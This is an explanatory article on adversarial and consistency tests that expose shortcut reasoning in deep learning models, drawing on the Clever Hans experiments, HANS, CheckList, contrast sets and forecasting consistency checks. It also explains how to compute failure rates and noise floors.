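# Adversarial tests for detecting and measuring systematic reasoning errors in deep learning models

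## How a correct answer can hide faulty reasoning

In an adversarial test of a deep learning model, the tester deliberately changes the model's inputs, or searches for inputs that cause errors, and counts how often the answers are wrong or inconsistent. Researchers use these tests because a model can answer questions correctly by a method that has little to do with the task. An ordinary test, which counts correct answers on a fixed set of questions, would give that model the same score as one that reasons properly. Adversarial tests are used on text classifiers, image recognition models, and language models that write out an argument before they answer.

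### What a model computes and what a score measures

A deep learning model is a long calculation that turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and combines the numbers it receives from the layer before. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, or for each word that might come next in a text. The multipliers are called weights, and a model can have millions of them, or billions if it is a large language model. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples.

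This is also why the models are opaque. An engineer can print every weight and every intermediate number and still not know which of them, if any, stands for "this sentence contains a negation". Arakelyan's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2024), contrasts deep models with earlier machine learning programs, whose built-in mechanisms laid out every step to a solution. Most methods for explaining a deep model work backwards from a finished prediction, for instance by marking the parts of the input that influenced it most, and their explanations do not reliably match what the model actually computed.

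Many language models now write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The same opaque layers that produce the answer also produce these steps word by word, so the steps are more output, though they look like a view of the calculation. Arakelyan points out that nobody knows exactly how much the written steps affect the final answer.

Researchers usually judge a model by its test accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in a set kept out of training. They typically create this set by randomly splitting one collection of examples into a training part and a test part. The test questions are new to the model, but they share the patterns of the training questions, including accidental ones.

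*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had sorted the pictures by location and not by shape. A rule like this, which gives right answers on the usual test data for reasons unrelated to the task, is called a shortcut. The paper also describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token visible in the picture,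 and relied heavily on each hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Much of the evidence for language comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on the same NLI data. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. On these pairs, the copies' accuracy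 ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The low scorers behaved as if a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, a rule that works well enough on ordinary NLI data.

### Reasoning as a rule

If two models can score alike and differ this much, a tester needs a definition of reasoning that refers to more than the score and can still be tested by observation. Arakelyan takes one from a debate in philosophy, defining reasoning as a directional process that links premises to a conclusion through a rule. In a deep learning model, the premises are the input, the conclusion is the output, and the rule is whatever the learned layers compute. This definition makes no claim about understanding, and under it the network that sorted stars by location was also reasoning, but by the wrong rule. Even such a minimal definition is useful, because different rules give different answers on suitably chosen inputs,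 and a tester can observe which answers the model gives.

Mistakes can be random or systematic. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Such errors are random if no feature of the question predicts them. A systematic error recurs more often than chance would explain whenever inputs share an identifiable feature. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, regardless of which is on top, will always get 52 − 17 wrong and 57 − 12 right. Half the pupil's answers may be correct even though the same faulty rule produced all of them.

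### Clever Hans

The method for exposing such rules is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Hans seemed able to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in September 1904 and found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments. He reports in *Clever Hans* that he held number cards up to the horse, sometimes so that the questioner knew the number and sometimes so that nobody present did. Hans got 98% of the answers right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody did. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated each sum with the total known. Because the two conditions alternated, fatigue could not explain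 the failures.

Hans was evidently getting cues from the questioner. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them can't explain the difference. The cue turned out to be a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Finally, Pfungst deliberately caused a wrong answer. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

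An ordinary test could not show whether the horse Clever Hans was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head, since both methods could give the same correct answer. Telling them apart required changing something that only one method depended on, such as whether Hans could see the questioner. The blinders also had to block his view completely. With an earlier, smaller pair, it was often unclear whether he could see past the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. His owner, von Osten, counted them as trials without sight and so concluded that Hans did not need to see anybody.

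### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017) applied much the same logic to software in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, an older experiment that influenced much later work. They tested programs that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a stretch of the text. Each original input was a paragraph and a question from a dataset called SQuAD. The altered input had an extra sentence at the end of the paragraph. This sentence looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. An input like this, which a tester builds or picks because it is likely to make a model fail, is called an adversarial input.

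They built the sentences in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change key words, so that the new sentence cannot answer the old question. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
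4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar independently, and three more throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The procedure then tried each surviving sentence on the model and kept the one that did the most damage. For scoring, write *p* for the paragraph, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer and *f* for the model. The measure *v* is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. Standard accuracy is the average of *v* over a test set *D*, and adversarial accuracy is the same average after the procedure *A* has altered each item:

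$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),f\big) \qquad \mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 (out of 100). One model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the addition of a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

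The altered paragraphs were also harder for people, whose score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when Jia and Liang tested them. But that test kept the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, which gives any reader several chances to make a mistake. In a milder variant that used a single approved sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen models still averaged about 47. The content of the wrong answers is more telling than their number. In a closer analysis of four models, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were matching words in the question to words in the text, and the added sentence shared many words with the question.

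Retraining apparently taught one model another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and reject a few familiar names. Training the model afresh with distracting sentences among its examples raised its score on the adversarial test from 34.8 to 70.4. When the researchers moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2.

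Those sixteen programs are long obsolete, and results for current models are mixed. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut the rate of correct final answers by 12.3 percentage points, and models that reason at length by default lost as much as models with no reasoning mode. But in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) still answered short logic problems perfectly with 128 irrelevant rules mixed in, although one model's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 rules. The kind of distraction may account for part of the difference. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell as the distracting material came to resemble the question more closely, and a plausible economics passage is presumably harder to ignore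 than a stray rule.

### Where the faulty rules come from

Arakelyan attributes reasoning inconsistencies to internal procedures, data imbalance and task complexity. The first category covers cases where a model's layers have learned surface patterns instead of the logic of the task, such as judging whether a review is positive from a single word, and no internal check catches the resulting contradictions. Data imbalance means that some labels, topics or types of example dominate the training data, so the model handles rare ones badly. Task complexity covers problems with many steps or nested operations, where a small early error makes all the later steps wrong.

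Adversarial tests mainly address internal procedures, as do Arakelyan's own two, one that rewords NLI sentences and one that searches for damaging changes to images. The tester compares a model's answers to two versions of one question that should be about equally hard. Because the training data are the same for both versions and the difficulty is nearly the same, any difference in the answers is best explained by the rule the model applies. Internal procedures can't be fully separated from training data, however, because the model often learned that rule from lopsided data, as in the stars and moons example. An adversarial test can therefore show that a model uses a shortcut without showing how the model acquired it.

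A hypothetical example shows what such a comparison adds to an accuracy figure. Two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, then answer the same questions reworded without changing their meaning.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both wordings | 79 | 66 |
| Right on the original, wrong on the rewording | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong on the original, right on the rewording | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong on both wordings | 19 | 6 |
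| Accuracy on the original questions | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the reworded questions | 80% | 80% |

Even running the second test and comparing averages would not reveal the problem, because model B's losses and gains cancel out. Comparing the answers question by question shows that model A changes its answer twice and model B 28 times. Each of those 28 changes means that one of model B's two answers was wrong.

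Real models show a milder form of this. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put a long string of meaningless made-up words before each question and left the question itself unchanged. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.5 started at 80.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 79.0%, and the padding changed neither average by more than 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the chance of a right answer shifted on each question, in either direction, and subtracted the shift that repeated sampling alone would produce. The remaining shift averaged 2.4 points for gpt-5.5 and 4.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, the two models lost 10.0 and 15.9 points, respectively.

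## Deciding what the model should do when the input changes

Putting meaningless words in front of a question should not change its answer, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang could treat every shift beyond sampling noise as a fault. Other changes should alter the answer, and a model that keeps its original answer is then wrong. Before testers can count failures, they therefore need a rule, called the expected relation, for how the answer to the altered input should relate to the answer to the original. Software engineers have long used such rules to check programs whose correct output they can't look up, a practice called metamorphic testing. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same value for 30.5 degrees and 149.5 degrees, and engineers can check this without knowing the correct value.

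The table below applies four common kinds of expected relation to this problem: "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 15. How many are left?"

| The answer should... | Change to the problem | Expected result | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same | A farmer has eggs instead of a baker having rolls | The same number as before | That the change is irrelevant |
| change in a known way | The baker sells 16 rolls | One fewer than before | What the change does to the answer |
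| give way to a refusal | The problem leaves out how many rolls the baker made | The model replies that a number is missing | That the altered problem has no answer |
| fit the answers to related questions | A second question gives the number sold and the model's own answer for the number left, and asks how many the baker made | 24 | How the questions are connected |

The correct answer is 9. The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 11. Only some of the four relations would reveal this pupil's mistake to a teacher who had not worked out the answer.

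### When the answer should stay the same

The pupil answers 11 for both the rolls and the eggs, and passes. This kind of test, called an invariance test, detects only models that react to something they should ignore.

Invariance tests have the advantage of working on unlabelled data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a set of testing tools called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* and tried it on the November 2019 versions of commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. For the invariance tests, they changed an irrelevant detail in unlabelled tweets about airlines. They counted a failure if the predicted label changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. Replacing one place name with another made Google's service fail on 20.8% of the tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. Adding a random web address or user name made Amazon's fail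 on 24.8%. These tests don't measure accuracy, since a service that called every tweet positive would never fail them.

A tester who knows the correct answers can also count the wrong answers that stay the same when the input changes. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) attributed 29% of a leading NLI model's mistakes to the number of words that premise and hypothesis shared, and 13% to negation words such as "not". They then built tests around these weaknesses by attaching a statement that is always true. If a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h*, it also entails "*h* and true is true", and the other two labels, contradiction and neutral, also stay the same after the addition.

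The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% when the researchers added "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and to 39.5% when they added "and false is not true". Guessing would get 33%. Since neither addition changes the hypothesis's logical meaning, the larger drop with the second suggests that the word "not" itself lowered accuracy. The sentences are odd, but human annotators agreed with the intended label on 91% of a sample with the first addition.

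If a model gives the same wrong answer before and after the input changes, Naik and colleagues count an error but CheckList counts a pass, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared.

### When the answer should change

If the baker sells one more roll, one fewer must be left. The pupil's answer goes up from 11 to 12, because 6 minus 4 is more than 5 minus 4, so the teacher knows that something is wrong without solving either problem. This check would miss a pupil who always ends up with one roll too many, because that pupil's answers, 10 and then 9, are both wrong but still fall by one as they should.

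CheckList includes tests like this, called directional tests. Ribeiro and colleagues added sentences such as "You are lame." to the airline tweets and required only that the sentiment score not become more positive. Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The requirement is loose, because a service that ignored the added sentence would pass. Requiring an answer to fall by exactly one is much stricter, but few tasks outside arithmetic allow such an exact prediction.

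Testers who can establish the new correct answer can check for it directly, instead of checking only the direction in which the output changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test items by hand, usually to change the correct answer. In one dataset, the model must judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and an expert might change "two" dogs to "three". An original item and its edited versions are called a contrast set. The edits keep most of the item's wording, including any accidental pattern that a shortcut relies on, so the shortcut still gives the old answer. The experts worked without looking at a model's outputs, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model.

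Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. On DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, and it got only 39.0% of the sets entirely right. A model that classified film reviews got 77.8% of sets entirely right. One of the lowest figures was for a program that works out sentence structure and scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark. It had to decide, for example, whether the phrase after "demanded talks" belongs with the verb (as in "with great urgency") or the noun (as in "with local US commanders"). It got both versions right in 17.3% of such cases, so it was mostly attaching the phrase without regard to its content.

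The edited items were not much harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with no one answering items they had written, and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

Contrast sets and invariance tests each miss errors that the other can catch. A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test but fails any contrast set that contains two different correct answers. A model that reacts to irrelevant details may still do well on contrast sets, because all their edits are meant to matter. Contrast sets also take more time to write. An expert needed one to three minutes per item for most of the ten datasets, and about 15 minutes per item for sentence structure.

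### Making a shortcut and the correct rule disagree

A failed contrast set shows that a model missed something, but often leaves open what it was doing instead. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a suspicion about the shortcut and built a test set, HANS, in which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. (The swapped sentences in the experiment with 100 copies of BERT came from HANS.)

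The researchers mainly suspected the word-matching rule that the low-scoring copies of BERT seemed to follow. Training on MNLI, the standard dataset, would encourage this rule, because 2,158 of its examples support it and 261 contradict it. The researchers also tested two narrower versions of the rule. For each of the three versions, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000.

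| Suspected shortcut: a premise entails... | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made up of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
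| any complete grammatical unit within it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 98% | 16% |

Two controls ruled out simpler explanations. The researchers avoided absurd sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student, because a model could reject them without parsing the grammar. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction.

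BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Three older models scored between 67% and 77% there, and on HANS they got at least 93% where the shortcuts were right and at most 11% where they were wrong. HANS has only two labels, so a model that found the sentences confusing would get around 50% on both halves, while a model using the shortcuts would score nearly 100% on one half and nearly zero on the other. Averaging the halves would have hidden this pattern, since BERT's six HANS scores average about 55%, which looks like guessing. Crowdworkers also made mistakes, but their accuracy was similar on both halves, at 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it did not. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

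Still, the shortcuts don't fully describe BERT's behavior. It got none of the subject–object swaps right, but it got 39% of pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists" right. A model that only matched words would have failed on both types. McCoy and colleagues therefore concluded only that the models' behavior was consistent with the shortcuts. HANS also can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to include.

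One appeared when they retrained BERT on MNLI plus examples built like those in HANS. Its HANS accuracy rose to about 100%. They then repeated the training without the passive examples whose premise entails the hypothesis, such as the lawyer and actor example in the table's first row. BERT had previously got nearly all of these right, but now it got them all wrong. It had probably learned from the remaining examples that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

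### When the question becomes unanswerable

If the problem doesn't mention how many rolls the baker made, a model should point out that a number is missing. A model that has learned to expect a number after "how many are left" may supply one anyway. This relation detects answers that come from the form of a question, but it is little use for detecting bad arithmetic. A pupil with a faulty method of subtraction would still pass by noticing that there was nothing to subtract from.

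The tester doesn't need to know the answer to the original problem, but must be sure that the altered problem has no answer. The tester must also decide beforehand which replies count as declining, since a reply like "However many he made, minus 15" is reasonable. The test needs to include the original problem as well, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

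NLI already includes a mild form of this relation, since "neutral" means that the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Naik and colleagues created neutral pairs by swapping the premise and hypothesis in pairs about quantities. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds, but his having less than 750 does not settle whether he has 350. The six models they tested scored between 21.2% and 31.3% on the quantity test, below the 33% expected from guessing. These scores combine neutral pairs with entailments and contradictions, so they do not show how often the models chose one of the other two labels when the correct one was neutral.

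### When several answers should fit together

The teacher then tells the pupil that a baker sold 15 rolls and has 11 left, and asks how many he made. The pupil adds correctly and says 26. But the baker made 24, so the pupil's two answers can't both be right, and the teacher can see this without working out 24 minus 15.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in general form. Let *f* be the model and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the questions. *P* is a relation between the questions that a person can verify, and *Q* is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy. The model is consistent if

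$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

for all such questions. The true answers always satisfy *Q*. If the model's answers do not, they can't all be true, so at least one is wrong. The argument does not work in reverse, because false answers can satisfy *Q* as well. Asked whether more than 10 rolls are left, the pupil says yes, and asked whether 10 or fewer are left, the pupil says no. A claim and its negation have received opposite answers, as they should, and both answers are wrong.

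Knowing how a model's output should respond to a change in its input makes it possible to find errors in models that play or predict better than anyone who could grade them. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns and no castling, turning or mirroring the board can't affect who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tried seven such transformations on each of 200,000 positions. The rating moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, playing the program's own recommended move cut its estimate of Black's chances from 68% to 0%.

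They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but they would hardly disagree that a worse record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances.

These checks suit forecasts because nobody can grade a prediction about 2035 today. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. The researchers counted a violation if the mismatch was at least as serious as forecasting 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, which total 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the negation rule on 58% of question pairs taken from forecasting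 websites.

Inconsistency can also be expressed as money. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treated a model's probabilities as betting prices and calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share price would fall slightly the next day, 38.33% that it would rise slightly, and 81.67% that it would do one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. The gambler buys a third of a unit of each separate bet and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the gambler keeps a third of the difference in price, about 0.011 per unit staked.

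Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 to 0.199. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (where 1 means identical rankings). But forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

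That makes consistency risky to optimize. A forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by answering 50% to everything, as Paleka and colleagues note. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to obey one rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between rewordings of one question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Better methods may avoid this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports one that starts from forecasts on a cluster of related questions and improves both consistency and accuracy.

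Recent models violate the rules of probability less, at least on some problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked directly for the probability of a claim. Potash also asked separately how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful or careless, then combined these answers using the rules of probability. The direct and combined estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

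Because Potash built the problems so that the true probability was known, he could compare inconsistency with actual error. Write *a* for the direct answer, *b* for the combined one and *t* for the truth, all in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Then

$$|a-b|\;\le\;|a-t|+|b-t|$$

so a large gap between the two answers guarantees a large total error. It does not tell the tester which answer to distrust. On the items where Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was most inconsistent, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answers had the smaller average error. A small gap guarantees nothing. Where a model's two answers agreed to within 0.1 log-odds, its direct answer was still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. For a probability near 50%, that is an error of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

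## Choosing the error rate and estimating its uncertainty

Once a tester has chosen an expected relation, each altered input either satisfies or violates it. A study may summarize thousands of these results in a single percentage. The same results can give 5% or 50% depending on the formula, and chance may account for part of either figure.

### Three ways to count the same failures

Suppose a tester has *n* original inputs, or items, and makes *k* altered versions of each. Let *F*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the expected relation fails for version *j* of item *i*, and 0 if it holds. The per-variation rate *R* is the share of all altered versions that fail. The any-of-k rate *A*ₖ is the share of items with at least one failure.

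$$R=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}F_{ij}\qquad\qquad A_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}F_{ij}$$

Testers need *R* to estimate how often an ordinary rewording makes the model fail, and *A*ₖ if they are worried about someone who keeps trying new versions until it fails. Success rates for deliberate attacks are often of the second kind.

Each rate limits the other. An item without failures adds nothing to either. An item with at least one failure counts as 1 towards *A*ₖ, and as somewhere between 1/*k* and 1 towards *R*, depending on how many of its versions fail. Averaging over all the items gives

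$$\frac{A_k}{k}\;\le\;R\;\le\;A_k$$

The table shows how much the two can differ for 100 items with ten altered versions each, if about 50 of the 1,000 versions fail.

| How the failures fall | Per-variation rate | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five items fail in all ten versions | 5% | 5% |
| Every version has an independent 5% chance of failing | 5% | about 40% |
| Fifty items fail in one version each | 5% | 50% |

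The 40% figure assumes that each version fails independently with probability *p*. All *k* versions of an item then pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the expected any-of-k rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In practice, some items are more likely to fail than others. At the same average failure rate, this lowers the any-of-k rate, because repeated failures on one item count only once. A tester who found a per-variation rate of 5% and an any-of-10 rate of 15% could conclude that the failures were concentrated in a minority of items. A faulty rule triggered by some feature of those items would produce this pattern, but so could a few questions on which the model is unsure.

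The any-of-k rate also rises with *k*. If each version independently has a 5% chance of causing an error, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 64%. Two studies' figures are therefore comparable only if they tried the same number of versions. This is also why people's scores in Jia and Liang's experiment fell much further when the researchers kept the worst of several results for each paragraph.

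An average over all altered inputs can hide differences between mild and severe alterations. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore computes a separate rate for each strength of alteration, dividing the number of changed answers by the number of inputs altered at that strength.

If the correct answers are known, the tester can also calculate the net accuracy drop. Let *C*ᵢ₀ be 1 if the model answers original item *i* correctly, and *C*ᵢⱼ be 1 if it answers version *j* correctly. Then

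$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_{i0}-\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}C_{ij}$$

Gains cancel losses in this figure, so model B in the earlier hypothetical example had a net drop of zero.

Studies also differ in whether they report a drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy or in percentage points. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word to the end of each question. With strongly abusive words, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B fell from 24.4% to 15.6%, which the paper reports as a 36% decline relative to the original accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) padded questions with quotation marks, and the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. The paper reports this as a drop of 21.6%, meaning percentage points. Measured relative to the original accuracy, the drop is 50%, which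 is larger than Gemma's although the published figure is smaller.

### Which items belong in the denominator

Suppose that a tester changes the wording of 100 questions, once each, in a way that leaves the correct answers alone.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 58 | 12 |
| Original wrong | 7 | 23 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, a net drop of 5 points, but 19 results change. The 12 losses are 12% of all items, but 17% of the 70 that the model first answered correctly. More than 19 answers may have changed, because the model may have replaced one wrong answer with another on some of the 23 items it got wrong both times.

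Many studies calculate the error rate using only the items that the model answered correctly in their original wording. If the model can't answer a question in any wording, rewording it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so including many such questions would make an inaccurate model look stable.

However, any selection of items affects the rate. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with compressed versions that store numbers less precisely. One form of compression changed 15.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's results on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The researchers then removed questions whose result had never varied across ten runs of the original model with some randomness. The same compression changed 24.4% of results on the remaining questions.

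Selecting correct answers also has a flaw of its own, which is that some of them were lucky.

### The noise floor

A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 40 will get about 70 right, including 10 lucky guesses. If the tester runs the questions again without altering them, the model will get about 7.5 of those 10 wrong, which is a failure rate of 10.7% among the items it first answered correctly.

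To put this generally, let *q* be the chance that the model answers a given item correctly on a single run. It is right the first time and wrong the second with probability *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over items, written E, and dividing by the share answered correctly the first time gives the noise floor for this error rate:

$$\text{noise floor}=\frac{E[q(1-q)]}{E[q]}=1-\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}$$

In the guessing example, E[*q*] is 0.7 and E[*q*²] is 0.625, which gives 10.7% again. If the model in the table above worked this way, the tester should compare its 17% failure rate with 10.7% rather than zero.

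Models with the same accuracy can have different floors. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly has a floor of 30%, while one that always gets the same 70% of questions right has a floor of zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined repeated answers from many models and found that the values of *q* roughly follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the average accuracy. For that distribution, E[*q*²] equals *p*(1 + *p*)/2, so the floor is (1 − *p*)/2, or 15% for a model with 70% accuracy and 5% for one with 90%. This is only a rough guide, because Wang fitted the distribution to the pooled answers of models with similar accuracy, and a single model with little randomness in its answers will have a lower floor. Running the original inputs again measures the floor directly.

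An any-of-*k* rate has a higher floor because each extra run gives a lucky answer another chance to fail. With *k* reruns of the same input, the floor is 1 − E[*q*ᵏ⁺¹]/E[*q*]. In the guessing example, it reaches 14.3% after five reruns because almost all ten lucky items have failed at least once by then.

A tester can lower the floor by keeping only items that the model answers correctly several times in a row. In the guessing example, requiring three correct answers would cut the floor from 10.7% to 0.8%. But this also discards questions that the model answers inconsistently, where an alteration is most likely to change the answer.

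The net accuracy drop doesn't have this problem. In the guessing example, an identical rerun turns about 7.5 right answers wrong and about 7.5 wrong answers right, so chance increases the number of changed results but not, on average, the net drop.

A model's temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Testers often try to remove the noise by setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the word with the highest score. But small rounding errors can still change the answer. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command at temperature zero, 1.3% of the results changed, and using different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%.

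In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can turn small differences between questions into large ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 51%, and a rewording lowers this to 49%. At temperature zero, the model is right every time on the original and wrong every time on the rewording. The noise floor is zero and the failure looks consistent, although the probability of a correct answer fell by only two percentage points.

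A rate and its noise floor must also be on the same scale. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling the right software functions with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks ever changed between right and wrong. The paper reports that harmless rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning, but it appears to compare the spread of individual results under rewording with the spread of whole-run averages, which is naturally much smaller. On a common scale, its figures imply that about 2.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's results differed between two wordings and 0.1% between two identical runs. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, both figures were about 1%, which leaves no clear effect of rewording.

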